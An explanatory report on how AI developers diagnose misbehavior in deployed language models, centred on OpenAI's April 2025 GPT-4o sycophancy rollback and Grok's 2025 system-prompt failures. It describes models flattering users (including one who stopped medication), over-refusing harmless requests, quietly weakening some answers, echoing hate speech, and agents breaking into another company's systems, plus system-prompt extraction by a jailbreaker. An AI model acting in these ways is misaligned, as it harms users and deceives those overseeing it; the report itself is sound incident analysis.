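# How AI labs trace and fix reported misbehavior in deployed language models

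## How reported misbehavior is traced to a cause

A large language model is a program that continues text one word or part of a word at a time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer these models to the public as chat assistants and programming tools. Users sometimes complain that a model flatters them, refuses harmless requests or loses track of a task. Employees, outside researchers and monitoring programs also detect faults. A misbehavior report is any complaint or observation that a model has acted against its developer's stated intent. The developer must decide whether the reported fault is real, find its cause, fix it and check that the fix lasts.

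Most of the method comes from software engineering, where companies have long investigated failures of websites and networks. Language models are harder to investigate because much of their behavior comes from training, which leaves no lines of code for an engineer to read, and because the same question can get a different answer each time. The public record is also biased, because the companies that ran the models wrote most of it and choose how much of an investigation to publish.

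### The layers behind one answer

Five layers shape what a user reads. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) until it predicts the next piece of text well across a huge collection of documents. At this stage the model has no consistent manner of its own and can continue a sermon or a quarrel equally well.

Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from ideal responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, and the training system scores them and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. There are usually several of these scores, called reward signals, covering correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.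 How much each one counts shapes the model's behavior. A model can be updated this way many times without a change of name. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT.

The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, which the software places before the user's words. It is separate from the model's weights, so changing it requires no training. The harness is the software around the model that manages its context, tools and settings. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the harness controls how much effort the model spends on reasoning and which earlier reasoning stays in the conversation.

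The servers come last. For each token (a word or part of a word), they compute a probability for every candidate and then draw one, which is called sampling. They also route each request to a machine, sometimes incorrectly. InfoQ (2025) reported that one routing error at Anthropic affected 16% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 in its worst hour. Sometimes a developer changes the answer on purpose. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 openly redirected some requests about cybersecurity and biology to a less powerful model but, without telling the user, gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about building advanced AI. An investigator therefore needs to know which model answered, and under what restrictions, before asking why it answered that way.

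Suppose a user writes in: "It has started flattering me." Each layer could produce that symptom.

| Layer | A change that could produce flattery | A check that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A new base model learned from text with more gushing praise in it | Compare the old and new base models before any post-training |
| Post-training | An update rewarded answers that earned a thumbs-up | Run the same prompts on the weights from before and after the update |
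| System prompt | Someone added a line asking for warmth and encouragement | Delete the line and hold everything else fixed |
| Harness | A memory feature now inserts the user's hopes for a novel into every chat about it | Repeat the chat with memory off |
| Servers | A routing fault sends some requests to an older, more flattering model | Sort the flattering answers by the machine and model that produced them |

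The model may also be unchanged. The developer Simon Willison quoted figures that Anthropic published in 2026 on conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy, meaning undue agreement or praise, in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A user who used to ask about a career move and now asks about a marriage could therefore get more flattery from the same model. A single flattering answer is not evidence that the model changed, and even ten may not be enough if the user has changed subjects.

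### From complaint to repair

Google's engineers wrote a standard book on site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running. Its chapter *Effective Troubleshooting* treats an investigation as repeated hypothesis testing. Engineers observe the system, propose causes, and test each one by checking the records or by making a controlled change and watching the result. Applied to a language model, this process has seven steps.

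The developer first collects the report, which should describe the expected behavior, the actual behavior and, if possible, a way to reproduce it. A report such as "It has started flattering me" describes little more than the actual behavior. It would be far more useful if the user included the conversation, the date, the model's name and an older chat in which a similar request got a frank answer.

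During triage, the lab decides whether the report is credible, how serious it is and who will investigate. Google contrasts a problem that affects one user in unusual circumstances with an outage of the whole service. With a language model, severity depends on what the model said as well as how many users are affected, since praise for a weak poem does less damage than praise for a plan to stop taking medication.

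Reproduction means making the behavior happen on demand. Once engineers have a case that triggers it, they can move that case to a test system and run experiments that would be too risky on the public one.

Investigators can then locate the layer responsible. Google's engineers recommend splitting a system in half, finding which half misbehaves and splitting that half again. They also ask what changed last, which requires a record of every new version and setting. For the flattery complaint, an engineer might send the user's exact words straight to the model, without the product's system prompt or harness. If the flattery disappears, the weights alone do not explain it. Within a layer, investigators can remove one component at a time, a method called ablation. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, describes removing lines from a system prompt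 to measure the effect of each. After one of the evaluations showed a 3% drop in performance, the company withdrew a recent instruction to keep answers short.

Developers often limit the harm before they know its cause. Google tells engineers to restore service before they look for the root cause, while saving the logs they will need to diagnose it later. A developer can edit the system prompt, switch off a feature, or roll back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. If a rollback stops the misbehavior, the cause is among the differences between the two versions, though there may be dozens of them.

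A lasting repair changes whatever produced the behavior. If the model learned to flatter from a reward signal, an extra line in the system prompt may suppress the flattery, but a lasting repair requires changing the signal and training again. The developer then keeps the prompts that once drew flattery as a regression test and runs them on every later version.

Investigations can return to bugs already reported as fixed. In *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic announced on September 9 that it had fixed two bugs and was still investigating complaints about another model. Three days later it reported that one of the bugs had also affected a further model, and within minutes it changed the incident's status from "investigating" to "monitoring". It declared the incident resolved on September 17. Anthropic also thanked users on the page for detailed reports that had helped isolate the bugs.

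### Why reproduction is hard

Sampling is random by design, so an engineer who repeats a user's prompt may get a normal reply. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at temperature 0 the server always takes the most probable token. Answers still vary at that setting. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so with three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Adding a long list of numbers in a different order can therefore change the total slightly. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size, which depends on how busy the service is, can alter the order of addition. A tiny difference in the result can make a different token the most probable, and the two answers diverge from there.

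Engineers can remove this source of variation by fixing the order of the sums, though the model then runs more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of the method in SGLang, an open-source program for running models. With the order fixed, an investigator can replay one answer exactly, but measuring how often the model flatters people still takes many runs over varied prompts.

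Investigators may also have trouble examining the version that drew the complaint. The model may be gone by the time they look, and staff may not be using the same product as the public. While Anthropic was looking for a bug that made Claude Code forgetful, two unrelated experiments, one of them running only on internal systems, hid the bug from its engineers. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. Anthropic later promised that more of its staff would use the exact public build.

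Anthropic's internal privacy controls limit engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback, according to a company explanation quoted by Willison (2025). Submitting feedback therefore reports a problem and can also give engineers an example to study. Without it, a developer may have many complaints but no examples. Standard tests do not always reveal the problem either. Anthropic's evaluations missed the 2025 degradation partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. The faults also overlapped, and InfoQ quoted the company as saying that they produced "different symptoms on different platforms at different rates".

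### What counts as a root cause

A root cause is a factor whose removal would have prevented the behavior. This definition follows Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, which defines a root cause as a defect whose repair gives confidence that the event will not happen again in the same way. Investigators can test a suspected cause by removing it, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the behavior still appears. For the flattery complaint, that could mean retraining the model without the thumbs-up signal and giving it the same prompts. Because a model's behavior varies from one response to the next, this will usually make flattery less frequent rather than eliminate it.

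Retraining is expensive, and companies often don't do it. Google acknowledges that even in ordinary software, engineers can often find only probable causes, because several factors may together produce a failure that none would produce alone. Removing any one of those factors prevents the failure, so each one tests as a cause. Tests are more likely to mislead when each factor is enough on its own. If a reward signal and a line in the system prompt can each produce flattery without the other, removing only one changes little, and an investigator who tests them separately may wrongly rule out both. The investigator would have to remove both at once to see their effect.

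Some engineers reject the term "root cause" altogether. Surfing Complexity's *You can't judge risk in hindsight* (2024) objects that working systems are full of latent defects, none of which is enough by itself to bring the system down, and that calling them root causes obscures how the system normally succeeds. This is a good objection to any postmortem that names a single cause. It is a weaker objection to the counterfactual test, which determines only whether the failure would have happened without the defect, because a defect can be necessary without being sufficient and an incident can have several root causes.

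How far back to trace a problem depends partly on who is investigating. Google gives the example of a slow database, which is a symptom to the database engineer and a cause to the engineer whose website depends on it. Similarly, a product team might stop at finding that new weights made the model flatter users, while the training team still has to explain why training had that effect.

### Trigger, cause and missed check

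Postmortems, the written accounts that follow incidents, often don't separate what triggered the behavior, what made it possible, and why nobody caught it. In the flattery case, the trigger might be the release of an update on a Friday. A reward signal that favored agreeable answers made the behavior possible. Nobody caught it because no test before release measured flattery.

It is useful to separate the missed check from the cause because they need different repairs. Adding a test leaves the reward signal faulty, and the next fault that nobody thought to measure could still go uncaught after the signal is corrected. The two are easy to confuse because the missed check can also pass the counterfactual test, since the company would have held the update back if it had tested for flattery. Google's own definition also counts insufficient testing among possible root causes. O'Reilly's *Example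 Postmortem*, a Google sample about an imaginary outage of a Shakespeare search engine, has separate fields for root causes, trigger and detection. The trigger is a rush of traffic after the discovery of a new sonnet. The underlying fault is a leak of computing resources whenever a search finds nothing, which had been too small to notice in normal use.

Google's outage records suggest that a failure's trigger explains little about its root cause. *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, drawn from thousands of Google postmortems between 2010 and 2017, lists new program versions as the trigger for 37% of outages and new configurations for 31%. It sorts root causes into different categories, led by software faults at 41% and development process failures at 20%. Most incidents will have begun after an update, and knowing this tells engineers where to start looking.

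Detection deserves particular attention with language models because misbehavior such as flattery doesn't set off the usual alarms. A flattering answer arrives on time, with no error code, and reads well. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* says postmortems are even more valuable when an incident set off no alarm, because they point to gaps in monitoring.

### Where the postmortem came from

Google's *Postmortem Culture* defines a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, the response, the root causes and the actions meant to prevent a repeat. Google's engineers write theirs "blamelessly", which means they assume everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information available, and they ask why that information was wrong or incomplete. They do this because people who fear punishment hide mistakes. Google traces the practice to healthcare and aviation, where mistakes can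 be fatal, and PagerDuty's *The Blameless Postmortem* names the online marketplace Etsy as a pioneer of it in software.

These documents were originally written for colleagues. Public versions can be less detailed, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *Interesting Learnings from Outages (Real-World Engineering Challenges #10)* notes that some companies leave out relevant details they don't want customers to know. The format is nonetheless now used for model behavior as well as outages. When OpenAI published its longer account of GPT-4o's flattery in May 2025, Willison compared it to a good outage postmortem, except that the incident was a "personality bug".

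Companies used to publish little about how they traced misbehavior to a cause. In February 2023, a week after Microsoft opened a chat version of its Bing search engine to testers, the company reported in *The new Bing & Edge* that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or provoke replies in a tone its designers had not intended. Microsoft thought that the model lost track of which question it was answering in long sessions, and that it tended to mirror the user's tone, but described no experiment to test either idea. Microsoft soon limited conversations to six turns and added a setting for tone, which reduced exposure to the problem whether or not the diagnosis was right.

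A year later, Google's Gemini app produced images that misrepresented the race of historical figures. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, reported that Google paused the generation of images of people on February 22. The next day, Google's senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range was plainly wrong, and that the model had over time become far more cautious than intended, refusing harmless prompts. Google promised to test the feature extensively before restoring it. Raghavan did not explain which layer the tuning had changed, or why testing before the launch had missed these problems.

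## The GPT-4o sycophancy rollback of April 2025

When one of its models went wrong, OpenAI published far more about the failure than Microsoft or Google had about theirs. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made the chatbot praise bad ideas and encourage people's doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It then described how it trains such updates, which changes it suspected, and how this one had passed the checks before release, but it did not publish an experiment that would confirm the cause.

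### From release to explanation

Signs of trouble appeared in March, before the update, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. At the time, OpenAI's investigations team was looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but did not yet search conversations for signs of psychological distress.

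OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. It published no official changelog but mentioned changes to memory and better skills in science and mathematics (The Decoder, 2025). Users complained right away. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Other examples were more worrying. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) includes a report that ChatGPT said it was proud of a user who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls.

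OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days and decided by Sunday, April 27, that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29. The company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It did not say which part of the training had gone wrong. Willison (2025) called the post "relatively thin". OpenAI published a detailed account on May 2.

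### What outsiders found in the system prompt

Meanwhile, outsiders attributed the sycophancy to ChatGPT's system prompt, which OpenAI did not publish. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had tricked the model into revealing its prompt before and after the fix, Fortune (2025) reported. Willison (2025) compared the two versions in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* and found that OpenAI had replaced instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe" with instructions to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

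Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, had written that the update launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects", which seemed to support this diagnosis. But OpenAI later said that the "vibe" line was not the cause, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. If the line was already there, it cannot by itself explain why the flattery grew worse that week, though it might have added to the effect of something new.

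The model's weights had changed too, as the newsletter Interconnects pointed out, but the outsiders had compared only the system prompts because they couldn't read the weights. OpenAI described the new prompt as a temporary measure while it restored the old weights. It later wrote in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with that model, that system prompts affect a model's output less than post-training does.

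### How several good changes can add up to flattery

OpenAI often develops many small adjustments to training, tests them independently and then combines them into one model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

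One change added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI explained that a thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The company believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It had also seen ChatGPT's memory feature make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

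Suppose, as an invented example, that during training the model writes a frank answer and a flattering answer to a user's question about a weak business plan. Three reward signals score each answer from 0 to 1. The primary signal gives the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering answer 0.4. A signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gives them 0.3 and 0.9, and a third signal, which rewards a personal touch, gives them 0.4 and 0.7. The training system multiplies each score by its signal's weight and adds up the results for each answer.

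| Weights in the invented example | Frank answer | Flattering answer | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary 100% | 0.80 | 0.40 | Frank |
| Primary 70%, thumbs 30% | 0.65 | 0.55 | Frank |
| Primary 70%, personal touch 30% | 0.68 | 0.49 | Frank |
| Primary 40%, thumbs 30%, personal touch 30% | 0.53 | 0.64 | Flattering |

Engineers who tested either addition alone would find that training favors the frank answer. With both additions, the primary signal has only 40% of the weight, and training makes the flattering answer more likely. Removing either addition would reverse the result, so each one passes the counterfactual test for a root cause. The real update may have worked differently. OpenAI did not publish the weights of its reward signals, and it did not say that the changes to memory and data acted through those signals.

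Another weakness of the thumbs signal is that the person who rates an answer is usually the person who asked the question. Interconnects argued that this probably leads to sycophancy. Someone who has just described a business plan, for example, rates an assessment of their own idea long before finding out whether the advice was good.

### Why the release checks let it through

OpenAI ran four kinds of checks on a candidate model before release. The first, offline evaluations, used fixed sets of prompts to measure mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. The update generally did well on these tests. None of them specifically tracked sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's public statement of how its models should behave, included an instruction not to be sycophantic. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but hadn't made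 that work part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

Safety evaluations could block a release, but they concentrated on the harm a malicious user might do with the model's help rather than the harm of giving a well-meaning user bad encouragement. OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health, where encouragement can be dangerous, but its account doesn't include their results for the April update. It had begun to measure other misbehavior, including deception, but mostly to track overall progress, and those scores did not directly block a launch.

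In the "vibe checks", experienced staff talked with the model and judged whether it behaved well, and some said it felt slightly off. OpenAI wrote that these testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Employees described stronger concerns to The New York Times. They said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the candidate, known internally as HH, too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts could both be true if the discussion stayed outside the formal test results, but they give different impressions of how much the company knew.

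As a last check, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. A version called HH did best of several candidates. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The company measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. The test was a poor safeguard against the suspected fault because a model that had learned to win users' approval would score well on these measures.

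OpenAI released the update despite its expert testers' doubts because users in the A/B test had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". The company therefore had two separate failures to repair. It had no measurement of sycophancy, and it had given the A/B test more weight than the judgment of people who noticed a problem without such a measurement.

### How far the evidence supports the diagnosis

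The rollback is the main public evidence about the cause, but it reversed all of the update's changes at once, so it doesn't show which change was responsible. OpenAI had also rewritten the system prompt a day earlier, so users who noticed an improvement could not tell how much came from the prompt and how much from the weights.

An ablation could have separated the effects of the changes. To test three of the changes (user feedback, memory and fresher data), engineers could train a model on each of the eight possible combinations, from none to all three. They could then give every model the same prompts and compare how often it flatters. This would also show whether one change caused most of the increase in flattery. OpenAI describes no such experiment in its account and is suitably cautious, writing that the changes "may have played a part" and that user feedback was "likely amplifying"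 the shift.

Staff seem to have been more confident in private. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that several teams examined what went into HH and "discovered the culprit", which was that training had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. This is a simpler version of the public explanation about the thumbs data. The article doesn't describe a test that ruled out the other changes.

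OpenAI went back to an update from late March, known internally as GG. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries counted GG among them. The company kept GG because it did not want to lose the update's gains in mathematics, science and coding. If GG was already too flattering, a change that first arrived in HH could explain why the behavior got worse in April, but some earlier change must have started it. OpenAI did not look for that earlier change in its May 2 account.

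It is also unclear how new the thumbs signal was. In its April 29 post, OpenAI said it ordinarily used thumbs data to teach its models, but on May 2 it called the data an additional signal introduced in this update. Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the data this way for the first time, after collecting it for years. Perhaps OpenAI had previously used it in another part of training. If so, OpenAI should have said what changed.

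GG stayed in use through the spring and into the summer. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases show why it was too early to consider the problem solved when the rollback ended, although the newspaper's count can't establish that flattery caused any particular crisis.

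### What became of the promises

On May 2, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to treat behavior problems as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good or the evidence was hard to quantify. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to consider an opt-in trial phase for some updates, and to announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. In July, Georgetown Law observed that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification.

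The first detailed evidence that sycophancy had fallen came in August 2025 with GPT-5. OpenAI had scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used that score as a reward signal in training, where the suspected cause lay. On a fixed set of prompts, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy (lower is better), the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, and the slower reasoning version scored 0.040. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common from the fast version than from GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

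These are large improvements, though OpenAI did not explain in detail how it scored answers. If the grader used in testing resembled the one used in training, the model may have learned to score well with that grader, and the fixed test would then overstate the gain. The figures from real users are more persuasive because they come from a random sample of ordinary conversations. OpenAI also compared the model with the latest GPT-4o rather than with HH, the withdrawn update, so the numbers do not measure how sycophantic HH was.

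OpenAI's later system cards give much less information about sycophancy. *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) has no sycophancy score. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025), published with GPT-5.2, has no section on sycophancy. Neither does *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) or *GPT-5.6* (August 2026), which covers the models that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT. OpenAI may still run the tests internally, but without published scores, outsiders can't tell whether the improvement of August 2025 lasted.

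OpenAI did start publishing results for related problems. In an October 2025 update to GPT-5, it created new tests for emotional reliance, meaning an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. A model can flatter someone without making them dependent on it, so these scores can't replace a measure of sycophancy. They do show how the company responds when results on a behavior test get worse.

GPT-5.1 scored slightly worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance, and OpenAI released it while promising to investigate. GPT-5.2 improved on that score. In May 2026, 96.3% of GPT-5.5 Instant's answers complied with policy in long simulated conversations about emotional reliance, down from 99.5%, but the drop was not statistically significant.

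In August 2026 a larger drop was statistically significant. The updated GPT-5.6 Sol complied with policy in 90.1% of its answers in difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, down from 96.7% for the previous default model. OpenAI released it anyway, noting that trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable answers. In April 2025 OpenAI had also given a good A/B test more weight than a warning. The important difference is that the 2026 trials looked for bad answers instead of relying on whether users were pleased. But OpenAI had cautioned in the GPT-5.1 card that such trials are imprecise, because these bad answers are very rare and the number of users is small.

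System cards accompany released models, and a candidate that OpenAI rejected would probably never get one, so the cards can't settle whether the promise ever stopped a launch. The clearest example of a behavior test with the power to block a model is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes new "blocking" alignment evaluations that a model had to undergo before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. OpenAI introduced stricter controls because its agents had broken into another company's systems, not because of flattery in ordinary conversation.

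The commercial pressure behind the original decision also remained. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it did not aim to hold people's attention but still tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. By then, users could choose among several personalities, as OpenAI had promised in its first post.

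Fortune (2026) reported that users protested when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, partly because they found its successor cold. About 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o each day, which Fortune estimated at 100,000 people. A company that reduces sycophancy can lose its most attached customers, and that loss will count as a fault in a test of user satisfaction.

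### How outsiders measure sycophancy

Researchers have developed several ways to measure sycophancy without OpenAI's help. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses 1,000 posts from a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged all the posters to be at fault. The researchers check whether a model validates the poster, avoids direct criticism or accepts the poster's framing. They also present the same conflict from each side, and count a model as morally sycophantic if it tells both people they did nothing wrong.

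The paper compares answers from the public apps with answers from the API, which other programs use to send requests to a model. The two can differ because an app adds its own system prompt and harness, so a good score through the API is only partial evidence of what ChatGPT users receive.

*FIGS* (2026) tests longer conversations and also checks for the opposite mistake, withholding support when the user deserves it. With an ordinary system prompt, eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, failed between 26.2% and 64.4% of 390 sycophancy scenarios. A prompt that told the models to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all of them. But it also raised the failure rate in scenarios that called for validation, from 0.9% to 25.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 0.9% to 15.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's emergency prompt in April 2025 gave a similar instruction, and a developer who measured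 only sycophancy would miss the rise in withheld support.

Other studies give little reason to expect sycophancy to fade by itself. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) used a separate model to count the points in each answer that supported or opposed what the user was already inclined to do. It found no trend toward more sycophancy over time across 102 models from 17 companies, but 73.5% of them were less sycophantic than the average of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, the two OpenAI models in its main experiment. This casts doubt on the idea that GPT-5 had solved the problem for OpenAI, although the study's measure differs from OpenAI's own and the average doesn't show how sycophantic each model was.

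Sycophancy in Google's models rose in one generation and fell in the next. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gave Gemini 2.0 an average sycophancy score of 1.43, Gemini 2.5 a score of 1.83 and Gemini 3.0 a score of 1.48. The overall increase in Gemini 2.5 was small but statistically reliable, and most of it occurred in particular categories and model variants. A developer that tested only Gemini 2.0 and 3.0 would have missed it.

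### The dispute over intent

In October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they alleged that the company had engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced users' delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. The suits accuse OpenAI of violating consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults, as Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026) reported. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and pointed to its protections for young users, including parental controls and reminders to take breaks.

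The states' claim goes further than the postmortem, in which OpenAI presented sycophancy as an unintended result of changes that had looked beneficial. The complaints cover much more than the April update, and their allegations are not evidence of a training fault, but they make the unanswered questions about that update more important. In 2025, Georgetown Law had asked what OpenAI knew about sycophancy before the release, who approved the release, and what score would have stopped it. A court can order OpenAI to produce internal test results and messages, which could answer those questions.

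## Grok's system prompt failures of 2025

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, has an account on Musk's social network, X, that replies in public when a user tags it. In July 2025, xAI reported that after the account posted antisemitic messages, engineers removed lines from its instructions to find out which ones were responsible. OpenAI's report on GPT-4o included no such experiment. The antisemitic posts were the third of four episodes of misbehavior by Grok between February and July. xAI blamed the first three on instructions that should not have been in the prompt, but nobody found such an instruction in the fourth.

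### February: an order to ignore critics

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, and users soon got it to answer that Musk and Donald Trump deserved the death penalty. According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), the company added a line to the system prompt to stop such answers and promised a permanent fix once it had found the root cause.

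xAI let users read Grok's system prompt, and they then found another line instructing it to ignore all sources that mentioned Musk or Trump spreading misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee* (Nolan, 2025) reported that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone. xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out, and Babuschkin wrote, "If you ask me, the system is working as it should".

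It had revealed the fault, but only after the instruction had reached the public. In the posts Nolan quoted, Babuschkin announced no new check on who could edit the prompt.

### May: an edit that bypassed review

On May 14, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. One user had only asked about a baseball player's salary, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The replies stopped within a few hours, many were deleted, and xAI gave an explanation late the next day.

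VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* includes the company's statement. At about 3:15 that morning, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had circumvented xAI's code review. xAI made three promises:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change.
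- It would add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review.
- It would set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that automated systems had missed.

xAI did not publish the edit, name the employee or explain how the change had got past review. The missing text was a problem for researchers. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, a study of how outsiders can detect political steering, could not test the prompt because it had never become public. The text would also have helped people judge another of xAI's explanations. When Grok expressed doubt that the Nazis had killed six million Jews, the company blamed the same edit, as *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* reported. An instruction about South African politics would not obviously have that effect. Grok gave users its own version of the instruction, but language models often make up such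 details.

xAI should have recognized this weakness after the February episode. In both cases, one employee could change what a public chatbot said without a colleague's approval, and letting users read the prompt did not prevent that.

### July: eleven retired instructions

xAI's explanation of the July failure is much more detailed. *Groks instructies*, an unofficial copy of the statement, lists every instruction involved. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated code "upstream" of the Grok account, and the update added eleven deprecated instructions (ones the company had retired) to what the model received. Several were harmless, such as replying in the language of the post. Others told Grok to be extremely skeptical of mainstream authority and media, and unafraid to offend.

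The account then promoted antisemitic conspiracy theories and praised Hitler. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, members of Congress wrote that the account had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. xAI staff noticed the replies on the morning of July 8 and disabled the account at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update.

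To find the cause, xAI ran what it called "multiple ablations and experiments". Its statement doesn't describe the procedure, but engineers usually begin a prompt ablation with saved conversations that drew bad replies. They run these many times with the full prompt and count the bad replies. Then they delete one instruction and run the same conversations again. If bad replies become much rarer, the deleted instruction was contributing to them. If not, the engineers restore it and delete another.

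xAI blamed three lines, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) also quotes:

- The first told Grok to "tell it like it is" and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct.
- The second told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response.
- The third told it to reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and avoid repeating the post.

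xAI described most of the effects of the three lines collectively, saying they led Grok to ignore its "core values" in some cases to make a reply more engaging, and to reinforce views that users had already expressed in a thread, including hate speech. It attributed a separate effect only to the instruction about tone, which it said led Grok to put consistency with earlier posts ahead of answering responsibly or refusing.

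This explanation is plausible for an account that replies inside public threads. The earlier posts are part of the model's input, so in a hateful thread, an instruction to reflect their tone can be close to an instruction to write hateful replies. It is a weaker explanation for the Nazi references that, according to Engadget, Grok sometimes made unprompted.

xAI published no rates, no number of runs and no results for the lines in combination. The combinations matter because two of the lines overlap: reflecting a post's tone and replying like a human both encourage imitation. Engineers would also need to add each line by itself to a clean prompt to learn whether it was enough to cause the behavior.

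xAI deleted all eleven instructions, so the repair didn't depend on whether it had blamed the right three. It also reworked the surrounding code and simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies. The simulation was a good test of the repair, but it could not confirm that those three instructions were at fault, because the other eight were gone too. xAI said it had also added monitoring tools and new pre-release checks, and it promised to publish the account's new prompt.

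### Why the May safeguards failed in July

The published prompts did not include the text that xAI blamed. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison searched the history of published prompts for the line about political correctness and could not find it. xAI updated that collection by hand, and Willison recommended updating it automatically whenever a new prompt went live. Automatic updates might still have missed the July instructions if they copied only the prompt file, because other code had added those instructions. A reliable record would have to include the complete text sent to the model.

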